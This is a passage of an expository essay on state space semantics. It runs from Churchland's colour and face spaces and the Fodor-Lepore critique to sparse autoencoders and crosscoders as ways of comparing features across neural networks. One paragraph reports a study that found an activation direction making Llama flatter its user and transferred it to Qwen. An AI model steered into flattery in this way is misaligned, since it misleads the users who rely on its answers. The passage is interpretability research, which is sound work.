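# State space semantics: absolute and relative position in activation space as a test of shared meaning

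## Activation spaces and the problem of comparing them

State space semantics is a theory about what gives the internal states of a brain or an artificial neural network their meaning. The philosopher Paul Churchland began to develop it in the 1980s. The theory treats a network's response to an input as a point in a space with one dimension for each responding unit, and holds that the point's location determines what the network represents. Prinz (2012), in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, describes the theory as holistic, prototype-based and, because it tries to explain meaning by the workings of nerve cells, "neurally reductionist". Much of the dispute over the theory is about whether "location" should mean a point's coordinates or its distances to other points. Either is enough to identify a point within one network, but matching points between two networks by coordinates can give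 different results from matching them by distances, so it matters which of the two determines meaning.

### From units to points

An artificial neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection between two units has a number called its weight, which represents the connection's strength. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies each activation from the previous layer by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The first layer encodes the input, the last gives the output, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights. Usually, a program runs examples through the network, compares each output with the right answer, and works backwards from the error to adjust every weight slightly in the direction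 that reduces it. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that turns written English into speech sounds, had 309 units and 18,629 weights, and its designers did not program any pronunciation rules into them.

If a hidden layer has only two units, a picture of a tomato might drive the first to 0.9 and the second to 0.2. The list (0.9, 0.2) is the layer's activation vector for that picture, and it can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis per unit. A strawberry might give (0.8, 0.3) and a lime (0.1, 0.7). Three units require a three-dimensional graph, and nobody can draw the graph for eighty, but the arithmetic stays the same. The space that contains all these points is the layer's activation space. Philosophers usually call it "state space", and neuroscientists use the same construction for living tissue, with one axis for the firing rate of each recorded neuron.

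The ordinary distance between two points **x** and **y** is

$$d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

where *i* runs over the units. The tomato and the strawberry are about 0.14 apart, the tomato and the lime about 0.94. One can also draw an arrow from the origin to each point and measure the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

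That gives roughly 8 degrees for tomato and strawberry and 69 for tomato and lime. Here the two measures rank the fruit the same way, but they don't have to. If dim light halved both activations for the tomato, to (0.45, 0.1), the new point would lie 0.46 from the old one, but the angle between them would be zero, because angle depends only on the proportions of a response, not its overall strength.

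In a trained network, inputs that call for the same answer tend to produce points that cluster together. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023), a thesis that tests Churchland's ideas on many small networks, shows this for a network with three hidden units that learned to sort five colours from measurements of reflected light. Each colour has its own region of the activation space. The average of a category's points is its prototype point. If a cherry at (0.7, 0.1) joins the tomato and the strawberry, the prototype of the three red fruits is (0.8, 0.2). The tomato lies 0.1 from it and the cherry 0.14, so on Churchland's reading the cherry is slightly less typical than the tomato. A concept is the whole region, with the prototype at its centre. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, draw a space that an irregular surface cuts in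 two, with one prototype on each side. They allow a prototype to be a small volume as well as a point.

NETtalk formed such clusters without anyone planning them. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes how researchers analysed the network's 80 hidden units. (This is Patricia Churchland; elsewhere "Churchland" means Paul.) For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* with the hard sound in "cat", they averaged the units' activity over all the words with that pairing. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. Typically about fifteen units were highly active for a given pairing and the rest were nearly silent. All the vowel points fell together, and so did the consonants. The vowels grouped by letter, with every pronunciation of *a* in one family, while the consonants grouped more by sound, so that /p/ and /b/ were close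 together.

### Churchland's colour space

From here on, the main example is human colour vision, which is simpler than NETtalk. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Churchland drew it as a space with three axes, each for the response to one range of wavelengths, much as the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. Every visible colour is then a triple of activity levels. Orange lies between red and yellow, far from blue. In *Brainwork*, a review of the book, McCauley (1993) says the picture is attractive because when two colours look closer to each other than either does to a third, their points are also closer to each other than either is to the third point.

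McCauley also distinguishes the redness of the tomato from the experience of seeing red, which writers on colour easily confuse. Churchland identifies the redness with three reflectances, the shares of light that the tomato's skin reflects in each of three bands. Churchland identifies the experience with a pattern of neural activity in the perceiver, which is a position in colour space.

Churchland meant the scheme to apply far beyond colour. In *Representation and high-speed computation in neural networks*, Churchland (1990) makes the general claim that the brain represents particular states of affairs by positions in a suitable state space. Taste is the first example in a later part of the chapter, which Leitl (1997) typed out for a mailing list in *Paul M. Churchland end (IV)*. The tongue sends the brain four signals, for sweet, sour, salty and bitter, so a taste is a point in four dimensions.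 If people can tell apart ten levels on each axis, they can distinguish 10⁴, or ten thousand, tastes. Churchland also offers, as a plausible suggestion, a space for faces with about twenty axes for features such as nose length and width of face. The number of axes is a guess, but five levels on each of twenty would give 5²⁰ positions, or some 95 trillion. Photographs of the young and the old Einstein would land near each other in this space. The scheme also covers movement. Three joint angles fix the posture of a cat's hind leg, and its stride is a closed loop through the space of those angles.

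### What a theory of content has to deliver

The content of an internal state is what the state represents, or is about. Churchland and Sejnowski give the example of someone who believes that Mars is warmer than Venus. The belief is about two planets, but neither planet has to have caused it. The believer may have heard it from a friend or inferred it from something else. The belief is false, since Venus is much hotter than Mars, but it is still about both planets. People can also think about things that don't exist.

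Any theory of content therefore has to allow for misrepresentation. One of Churchland's favourite illustrations is a face-recognition network built by Garrison Cottrell and a colleague, which Townsend describes in detail. Its hidden layer has 256 units, and training divided that layer's activation space into a region for faces and one for other scenes, with the face region split again into male and female. Shown photographs of strangers, the network got their sex right about 80 per cent of the time. In the other cases, we would naturally say that a man's face produced a point in the female region, or the reverse. But that description assumes that the region means "female" regardless of which faces produce points in it. If the region meant only "whatever produces points here", the network could never be wrong. A theory of content has to explain what makes the first reading correct.

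Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, philosophers at Rutgers University, were Churchland's most persistent critics, and they demand more of a theory of meaning than this. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) name four jobs for such a theory and think that a theory that did none of them would not be worth having. It should assign satisfaction conditions, the conditions under which a sentence or thought is true, which make error possible. It should show how the satisfaction conditions of a complex expression such as "brown dog" come from those of its parts. It should explain what a good translation preserves. And it should support ordinary explanations of conduct by belief and desire. If a woman wants to stay dry and believes that she won't unless she takes an umbrella, she will, other things being equal, try to take one. This explanation works because the desire and the belief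 are both about staying dry.

*Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts two approaches to where content comes from. On the first, a state represents whatever it varies with in a lawlike way, as a thermometer's reading varies with temperature. On the second, a state gets its content from its position in a larger system of states.

The second approach leads easily to meaning holism, the view that the content of each representation depends on its relations to many or all others in the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* quote a strong version from the philosopher Gilbert Harman: "What our words mean depends on everything we believe". Jackman (2017), in *Meaning Holism*, traces the view's appeal to how interconnected the uses of all our words seem, and much of its trouble to the conviction that meanings are largely shared and stable. If everything a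 person believes affects what they mean by "dog", then two people who disagree about anything may not mean quite the same thing by it. Churchland accepted holism. McCauley reports the position as holding that words refer, to the extent that they refer at all, through their places in a whole framework of belief.

### Two minds, two spaces

Two strangers can apparently share the thought that water is wet, even though their brains presumably don't match synapse for synapse. The same difficulty is easier to inspect in artificial networks. Training usually starts from random weights and often presents the examples in random order, so networks that perform a task equally well can end up with very different weights. Churchland and Sejnowski report that when researchers trained NETtalk repeatedly from different starting points, the individual hidden units differed greatly from one network to the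 next. Every network separated vowels from consonants, though the finer arrangement of the consonants varied.

Comparing the weights directly does not help much. Townsend points out that one can match weights only between networks of the same size, and that even then the result would be hard to interpret. Comparing the input and output layers is no better, because the designer chooses their codes by convention. That leaves the points in the hidden layers. Churchland had already moved in this direction in the 1989 book. In the passage that McCauley quotes, Churchland says that people react to the world in similar ways because their activation spaces have similar partitions, whether or not their synapses are similar. But Churchland still thought the weights mattered, because two systems with virtually the same partitions could learn differently from new experience, and one would need the weights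 to predict that difference.

What makes a point in one space mean the same as a point in another? The tomato was at (0.9, 0.2) in the first network. In a second network with three hidden units, it might produce (0.4, 0.1, 0.7), and the distance formula does not apply to two points with different numbers of coordinates. Distance can also mislead when the networks have the same number of units. A second two-unit network might give (0.2, 0.9) for the tomato simply because its units have swapped roles.

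Fodor and Lepore insist on distinguishing a neural space, where each axis is the activity of one neuron, from a semantic space, where each axis is a property that the represented things have to varying degrees. The taste space seems to be both, since its "sweet" axis is also the output of one kind of receptor. A face space with an axis for nose length is semantic. The 256 axes of the face network's hidden layer are neural, and an investigator would have to find out whether any of them also stands for a property of faces.

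Over the years, Churchland gave two answers to the question of when points in different activation spaces have the same content. The absolute answer is that they do when they have the same coordinates on axes that stand for the same properties. The relative answer is that they do when each lies at corresponding distances from the other points in its own space. In the colour space, for example, the content of orange depends on its levels on the three wavelength axes under the absolute answer, and on its position near red and yellow and far from blue under the relative answer.

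The debate over these answers ran for more than a decade. Churchland (1986), in *Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology*, set out the early version and applied it to the senses and the control of movement. The 1989 book extended it to concepts and scientific theories. Fodor and Lepore attacked it in 1992, in a chapter of *Holism: A Shopper's Guide*. The two sides exchanged replies in a journal the next year, and Churchland published a second reply in 1996, in a volume edited by McCauley. A 1998 paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, subtitled "the Fodor-Lepore Challenge Answered", shifted the theory's emphasis from coordinates to the distances between points. Fodor and Lepore rejected that answer in 1999.

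## Reading content from the axes

On the absolute account, each axis stands for a property, and a state's coordinate on that axis is the degree to which the state represents something as having that property. Two states with the same coordinates on the same axes have the same content, even if they belong to different brains, and a slight difference in coordinates makes for a slight difference in content.

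### The face space

Churchland's space for faces shows how this is meant to work. In *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995), Churchland drew a simplified version with only three axes, for features such as nose width and mouth size. Fodor and Lepore explain that placing a face at a position on an axis represents the face as having that property to that extent. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 1 and the third is the distance between the eyes. A point at (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) then represents a face with a broad nose, a smallish mouth and eyes a medium distance apart. Anyone else whose response to the face has the same coordinates on those axes represents it in the same way.

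This account allows for error, since a nose coordinate of 0.8 is wrong if the nose is narrow. It also predicts that faces whose points are close together will look alike, which psychologists can test. But the prediction depends on the choice of axes. If we replace nose width with the person's body weight, as Fodor and Lepore suggest, the distances no longer match how similar the faces look.

Even people who share every axis can disagree about similarity, because some axes may matter more to them than others. The distance formula then needs a weight *w* for each axis:

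$$d_w(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

Suppose Ann's face differs from Beth's only by 0.4 in nose width, and from Carol's only by 0.3 in mouth size. With equal weights, Carol looks more like Ann than Beth does. If mouth size counts double, the distance from Ann to Carol rises to 0.42 and Beth becomes the closer match. In Fodor and Lepore's own example, two people both rate philosophers and engineers by how well read they are. One thinks this matters for philosophers but not for engineers, and the other thinks the reverse. The coordinates alone don't settle how similar their concepts of an engineer are.

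Some neurons behave rather like axes of a face space. Scientific American's *How the Brain Reads Faces* describes experiments on cells in a brain area that responds to faces. Almost any face, even a crude cartoon, made each cell fire vigorously, although the experimenter had expected each cell to pick out particular individuals. The experimenter therefore drew cartoon faces with 19 adjustable features, including mouth height and the distance between the eyes. In macaques, many such cells fire faster or slower in step with the size of a feature, as a coordinate should. However, the strength of this effect depends on whether the face is whole and upright, so the firing rate isn't a context-free measurement of the feature.

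### Hidden units as microfeatures

The experimenter chose those 19 features, but training determines what a network's hidden units respond to. To label a hidden unit, investigators usually collect the inputs that activate it strongly and look for what they have in common. The small property these inputs share is the unit's microfeature, which the unit supposedly represents. The activation vector as a whole then represents a mixture of microfeatures, each weighted by its unit's activity.

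Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, thinks that this way of reading hidden layers comes from treating them like output layers. In a network that sorts colours, an output unit stands for red because the designers trained it to, but they never assigned anything to the hidden units. Shea lists several problems with assuming that each hidden unit still stands for its own property. The properties tend to be complicated and disjunctive; for example, a unit might respond to wide noses, or beards, or light from the left. Adding or reinterpreting a unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer. Networks that have learned the same task rarely have the same contents, and the properties assigned to the units do little to explain how a network gets new examples right.

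The odd properties aren't much of a problem for Churchland, who never expected the brain's categories to match those of everyday psychology. The mismatch between networks is more serious, because the absolute account was supposed to provide a test for when two networks share meanings. On the microfeature reading, they almost never do, even when they do the same job equally well.

### Why these axes and not others?

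One of Fodor and Lepore's objections concerns the choice of axes. We might locate the typical apple in a space of colours, where it has a high value for red, but we might equally locate red in a space of fruits, where it has a high value for apple. Fodor and Lepore ask what, if anything, makes the first arrangement right. They compare this to the old puzzle of why we should define "mother" in terms of "parent" rather than "parent" in terms of "mother".

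The choice of axes matters because the theory explains similarities between points but not what the axes mean. If red is an axis and apple is a point, the theory can describe how red an apple is but can't explain what red is. Each property that becomes an axis is one more meaning left unexplained. At the extreme, every concept has its own axis, and its value is 1 on that axis and 0 on all the others. Any two concepts are then exactly √2 apart, so the concept of a dog is no closer to the concept of a wolf than to the concept of Tuesday. Fodor and Lepore call such a theory "disquotational" because its only account of what "dog" means is that it means dog.

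A brain's wiring determines a set of neural axes, one for each unit, so the philosopher doesn't choose them. But the wiring doesn't determine whether a given unit's activity represents a degree of redness, a degree of resemblance to an apple, or something else that varies along with both. Fodor and Lepore anticipated the appeal to wiring. *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, Fonseca's Portuguese study of the dispute, quotes their remark that one could stipulate that the axes express only psychophysical or neurological quantities. They say the result would then not be a semantics, because a semantics sorts mental states by their contents and not by their causes.

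### What gives an axis its meaning?

Even if the choice of axes is settled, two people's states can have the same coordinates on the same axes only if there is a fact about when their axes are the same. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) quotes Fodor and Lepore's 1992 statement of this difficulty: concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space, and spaces can be the same only if their semantic dimensions are. To decide whether your nose-width axis is the same as mine, we need to know whether the two axes mean the same thing, which Fodor and Lepore call "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

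Using position in a space to explain the axes' meanings as well leads to either a circle or a regress. In Fodor and Lepore's view, placing a concept on an axis makes a certain inference part of the concept, such as the inference from being an apple to being red. If that inference helps fix the meaning of "apple", it can't also fix the meaning of "red" without circularity. One could instead give the red axis its own position in a further space, with axes such as brightness and warmth, but those axes would need meanings too, and so on without end.

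A holist may accept the circularity and hold that all the concepts in a system fix one another's meanings at once, as the distances between towns fix their positions on a map. The axes then have no special role, and the proposal becomes the relative account.

The obvious way to stop the regress is to say that an axis gets its meaning from the world. The red axis means red because red things cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they ask why only axes should get their meaning this way. If causal contact with red things is enough to give one mental representation its content, causal contact with dogs should be enough to give the dog concept its content, and there would be no need to mention its position in any space.

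Churchland could point out that light of certain wavelengths acts on receptors in the eye more or less directly, whereas a dog affects the brain only through its shape, sound, smell and so on. The position of a point in the space would then explain how the brain can respond to dogs at all. I think this shows that the space could be an important part of the mechanism. It doesn't yet show that the position is part of the meaning, which is the claim of state space semantics.

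Fodor and Lepore suspect that the gap in the theory doesn't bother Churchland because he assumes, "deep down", that only sensory properties can be axes. That assumption would answer both objections. Colour would be an axis and apple a point because eyes detect colours and nothing detects apples as such. Receptors would tie each axis to the world. The assumption would also give a criterion for when two creatures share a space. As Fonseca reports the idea, they share one if their sense organs are identical in every detail.

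Answering the objection this way requires a strong form of empiricism, the doctrine associated with David Hume that all concepts are combinations of sensory ones. It is hard to see which combination of colours, sounds and smells could make up the concept of a president or a prime number. Fodor and Lepore therefore regard this answer as fatal. Prinz argues that empiricism is more workable than it looks and might let state space semantics survive their objections, though it also raises new problems for the theory.

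### Churchland's replies

Neither side wanted to revive Hume, which Prinz calls a rare point of agreement. Churchland's second reply, from 1996, as Fonseca describes it, appeals to a face network from Cottrell's group with about 4,096 input units, 80 hidden units and 8 output units. Pictures of what six of the hidden units respond to show blurry, face-like patterns, and none of the six detects noses, mouths or anything else with a familiar name. Yet the 80 hidden units together let the network tell faces apart with nearly perfect accuracy. Churchland takes this kind of coding to be standard in neural networks.

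Churchland adds that Fodor and Lepore's problem is about language, and that connectionists, who study the mind through such networks, aren't trying to solve it. Most animals think without language, so a theory of their representations shouldn't start from words and sentences. Fonseca finds this persuasive as a defence. If each unit contributes a little to everything, it makes no sense to ask which word gives the content of one axis. But Fonseca thinks Churchland can't then claim to have explained concepts, because the network only sorts whatever is in front of it and can't call up a face in its absence, as someone with a concept can.

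The example counts against the charge that every axis is sensory, at least for hidden layers, but it also counts against the absolute account. In the drawing of the face space, a coordinate of 0.8 had a content because the axis was nose width, whereas 0.8 on unit 31 of the trained network means a good match to a blurry pattern that another network may not have. Churchland can keep the coordinates, but we can no longer use them to determine when two networks share a content.

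By 1998, according to Fonseca, Churchland conceded that the earlier formulation may have contained some Humean empiricism. Churchland also accepted that people differ in how their neurons are causally linked to the world and in how many neurons they have, even near the senses, so sensory axes wouldn't give people a common space either. On the new position, which Shea quotes, a point gets its content "not as a function of its position relative to the constituting axes". Churchland did not abandon the earlier view entirely. In the same paper Churchland stood by the earlier replies, and in 2002 Paul and Patricia Churchland still described a representational space as one whose dimensions are neurons. The new position is firmer in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, where Churchland compares two face networks without regard to what any axis signifies and says that such networks will typically have no axes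 in common.

### Swapping two units

A simple piece of arithmetic shows why unit-by-unit comparison fails, whatever one thinks about meaning. Take a network with two hidden units, whose output is twice the first activation minus the second. A red card produces the activation vector (0.9, 0.1), and a green card produces (0.2, 0.8). The outputs are

$$2(0.9) - 0.1 = 1.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(0.2) - 0.8 = -0.4$$

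If we now exchange the two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the red card produces (0.1, 0.9) and the green card (0.8, 0.2). Because the outgoing weights also change places, the outputs are still −0.1 + 2(0.9) = 1.7 and −0.8 + 2(0.2) = −0.4. No test of the network's behaviour could detect the exchange. But if we compare coordinates in order, the new network's response to red is 1.13 away from the original network's response to red and only 0.14 away from the original network's response to green.

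The same holds for a layer of any size. Write the hidden layer as **h** = *f*(*W***x** + **b**), where **x** is the input, *W* holds the incoming weights, **b** holds the constants, and *f* acts on each unit separately. If *V* holds the outgoing weights and *P* reorders the units, then

$$f(PW\mathbf{x} + P\mathbf{b}) = P\mathbf{h}, \qquad (VP^{-1})(P\mathbf{h}) = V\mathbf{h}$$

Three units have six possible orders, and the 80 units of the face network have about 7 × 10¹¹⁸. There is no reason to expect two networks trained from random weights to end up with the same order.

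A defender of the absolute account can match the axes by what they stand for instead of by their order. In the example, one unit in each network responds mainly to red, and if we pair those two units, the coordinates agree again. This works when the units have recognisable properties, but it requires us to know what each axis means before we compare any points, and Fodor and Lepore said the theory couldn't tell us that.

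The function *f* determines which changes are possible beyond reordering. Many modern networks use a rectifier, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In such a layer, one can also multiply a unit's activation by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The S-shaped function common in the 1980s doesn't allow this, but it does allow one to replace a unit's activation with 1 minus its value, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, and adjust the weights and constants to compensate.

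With either function, an arbitrary rotation would generally change the network's behavior, because rotating before applying the function gives a different result from rotating afterwards. For example, a rectifier turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which the rectifier leaves unchanged. The unit axes of a rectified layer are special in this sense, but that doesn't show that each one stands for a property.

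Where no such function acts on the separate coordinates, one can apply any rotation and adjust the weights to keep the output the same. If the hidden layer in the card example just passes on its weighted sums, one can turn (0.9, 0.1) into (0.57, 0.71), turn the outgoing weights from (2, −1) into (2.12, 0.71), and still get 1.7. One can also rotate the residual stream in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. After folding some details of how the model rescales this list into the weights on either side, one can rotate the list and adjust those weights to match. A property may still vary along some direction in the stream, but that direction needn't be the axis of any one coordinate.

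### Copies of one parent

One can compare coordinates directly when the networks' history guarantees that their axes correspond. Developers often make specialised models by fine-tuning, which means training a copy of an existing model further on new examples. The copy starts with the parent's weights, so unit 31 is the same in both, and every input produces the same activation vector. Fine-tuning then changes the weights in small steps, and no step exchanges two units. If the changes stay small, one can subtract the parent's activation vector from the copy's to see which units now respond differently. This also works for the residual stream, because the copy inherits the parent's orientation.

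Averaging two networks' weights indirectly tests how long the correspondence lasts. If we average the card network with its swapped twin, both hidden units get the same incoming weights and always have the same activation, so the network loses the contrast between them. Two networks whose average still works well probably have units in matching roles. In *What Is Being Transferred in Transfer Learning?* (2020), Behnam Neyshabur, Hanie Sedghi and Chiyuan Zhang mixed the weights of pairs of image classifiers in varying proportions. Performance held up in every mixture when both classifiers had started from the same pre-trained network. It dropped in the intermediate mixtures when they had started from random weights, even identical ones. So a common starting point isn't enough. Presumably the starting network must already have learned enough to settle what its units do.

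In *Model Soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took this further by averaging the weights of many fine-tuned copies of one image model. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single copy. One of their recipes left out any copy that made the average worse, so starting from the same model didn't guarantee that a copy could be usefully included. Both studies are about weights and performance, and neither shows that individual activations stay the same.

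Identical activations would not settle what the copies represent either. Suppose fine-tuning left the card network's hidden layer alone but changed its outgoing weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2). The red card would still produce (0.9, 0.1), but the output would be −0.7 instead of 1.7. Someone who thinks that content depends partly on what a system does with a state could say that the content had changed even though the coordinates were the same. The method also can't be applied to human beings, because no two people started out as copies of one trained brain.

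## Finding common axes with learned features

Separately trained networks have no common parent, so their units don't correspond. But the absolute account only requires semantic dimensions, and a semantic dimension could be any direction in activation space along which a recognisable property varies (a "feature direction"), not just the activity of one unit. If two networks both have a direction for redness, we can compare how far their points extend along it, even if one network has twice as many units as the other.

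A point also extends equally far along a feature direction after the rotation that scrambled the card network's coordinates, as long as the direction is rotated too. The rotation moved the red card from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.57, 0.71) and the first unit's axis from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). To find how far a point extends along a direction of length 1, one multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the products. For the rotated card this gives 0.57 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.9, the same as before. It is hard to find the rotated direction when the rotation is unknown.

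### Why single units respond to unrelated things

Finding common axes would be simpler if every property had its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron responds only to red and another only to left-facing curves. Some real units come close to this, but many units in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

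One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that aren't at right angles. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent whether a text is about cats, tennis or algebra. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for tennis and (−0.5, −0.87) for algebra. The first unit's activity is then 1 for cats and −0.5 for tennis or algebra, so no single topic describes what the unit does.

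A text about tennis alone produces the point (−0.5, 0.87). Its readings along the three directions are −0.5 for cats, 1 for tennis and −0.5 for algebra, and a rectifier removes the negative ones. But a text about a cat that plays tennis produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for cats and tennis are both 0.5 instead of 1. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It stays low if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once. Real layers can also keep it low because they have thousands of dimensions, which allows many more directions than units to lie nearly at right angles to each other.

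### Rebuilding a point from a few directions

To find the directions, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, a simple second network whose inputs are the activation vectors of the first. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

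where **h** is the activation vector and **z** has one number for each feature. There are usually many more features than units, for example 16,384 features for a layer with 2,304 dimensions. The encoder matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> gives every feature a score, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. In a common version called TopK, σ keeps only the *k* highest scores, and *k* might be 64. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction **e**<sub>i</sub> of length 1, so the second equation rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions:

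$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{e}_i$$

The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. Versions that don't fix *k* add a penalty for using many features.

The layer for cats, tennis and algebra is small enough to compute by hand. If the three directions serve as both encoder and decoder and the constants are zero, the encoder's scores for the point (−0.4, 0.7) are −0.4 for cats, 0.81 for tennis and −0.41 for algebra. A rectifier changes the negative scores to zero, leaving (0, 0.81, 0). The decoder then returns 0.81 × (−0.5, 0.87), which rounds to the original point. The new description has three numbers instead of two, but only the one for tennis isn't zero.

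The autoencoder learns a feature for tennis without being given the concept. After training, a person or, more often, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second step tests whether the description predicts which new texts will activate the feature. This is much like labelling a hidden unit with a microfeature, except that the autoencoder has first searched for directions that are easier to label.

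### Why this dictionary and not another?

Many dictionaries can describe the same activation vectors, so Fodor and Lepore's question about why red should be an axis and apple a point comes up again. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a mathematical answer in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a dictionary of *M*, that the directions are distinct enough for the features to be recoverable, and that the inputs cover the combinations of features thoroughly. They prove that no other dictionary of the same size describes all the vectors with *K* or fewer features each. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2*K* features for some inputs.

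They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person sees a tree in a field and has to call it a "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks are more efficient. By the same reasoning, an efficient dictionary has no entry for "red apple" if the network also has to handle green apples and red tomatoes.

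This improves on the old situation, in which the philosopher chose the axes. It does not make red more basic than apple, though, because both can be directions in the dictionary and neither has to define the other. The theorem also depends on its first assumption, that a network's activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption, so they derive predictions from it and test them on real dictionaries.

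### One dictionary for several networks

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one network. A crosscoder describes two or more at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method, which for networks A and B comes to

$$\mathbf{f}(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^A_{enc}\mathbf{a}^A(x) + W^B_{enc}\mathbf{a}^B(x) + \mathbf{b}_{enc}\right)$$

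$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}^A(x) = W^A_{dec}\mathbf{f}(x) + \mathbf{b}^A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^B(x) = W^B_{dec}\mathbf{f}(x) + \mathbf{b}^B$$

where **a**<sup>A</sup>(*x*) and **a**<sup>B</sup>(*x*) are the two networks' activation vectors for the same input *x*, and ReLU is the rectifier. Each feature has a single activity level for each input but a separate direction in each network. The two directions can have different numbers of coordinates, so the networks can have different widths. If a feature's direction in one network has almost no length, the feature contributes nothing to rebuilding that network's vectors, and researchers count it as exclusive to the other.

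Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, and the two models shared the rest. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, as one would expect when one model is fine-tuned from the other, but a few thousand had very low or negative alignment. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

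The method is more useful for this question when the models have no common parent. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error twice. They therefore reserved some features for each model. One feature reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and one reserved for Llama controlled its claims of American superiority.

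They also used the shared features to translate a direction that the crosscoder had not learned. They first found a direction that makes Llama flatter its user when added to its activations. They then picked the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, giving more weight to the closer features. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter its user in a very similar way.

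Features that look exclusive to one model need more caution. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many features in reserved slots correspond to concepts that both models have. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features in ordinary crosscoders tend to activate on many unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret.

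For vision models, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, built a similar tool with a stricter training task. At each training step, they encoded one randomly chosen model's activation vectors into features and tried to rebuild every model's vectors from those features alone. They used three models that different groups had trained for different purposes. Of the 6,144 features, more than a thousand were active about equally often in all three models, and the features that were most often active in all three at once also tended to contribute most to the rebuilding. Some features, including several for lines that converge with perspective, were active only in one of the models, DinoV2.

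Later work covers more models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains a dictionary of 32,768 features on four language models, and the dictionary also works on a fifth that was not used in training. For 590 of the features, the study compared the inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap was 0.57, where 1 means identical sets of inputs. The newest study, *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), splits each model's features into a shared part and a private part. The shared part was enough to find an item's counterpart in another model, while the private part did barely better than guessing.

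These results show that a common set of axes is possible, which wasn't obvious in the 1990s. But joint training favours features the models share, so it can miss the axes that would best describe each model separately. When Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder on each vision model, only 23 to 38 per cent of the universal features had a reasonably close counterpart in that model's autoencoder. A harder test is to analyse each network on its own before looking for matches.

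### Matching features by when they are active

Two features from different networks can't be compared by direction if their spaces have different numbers of dimensions. But one can run matched inputs through both networks, record each feature's activity on every input, and calculate how closely the two records rise and fall together. This is the ordinary correlation,

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\text{mean}\left[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

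where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the activity of feature *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each record. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the first network has a feature A and the second has features B and C, with these activities:

| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Strawberry | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Lime | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |

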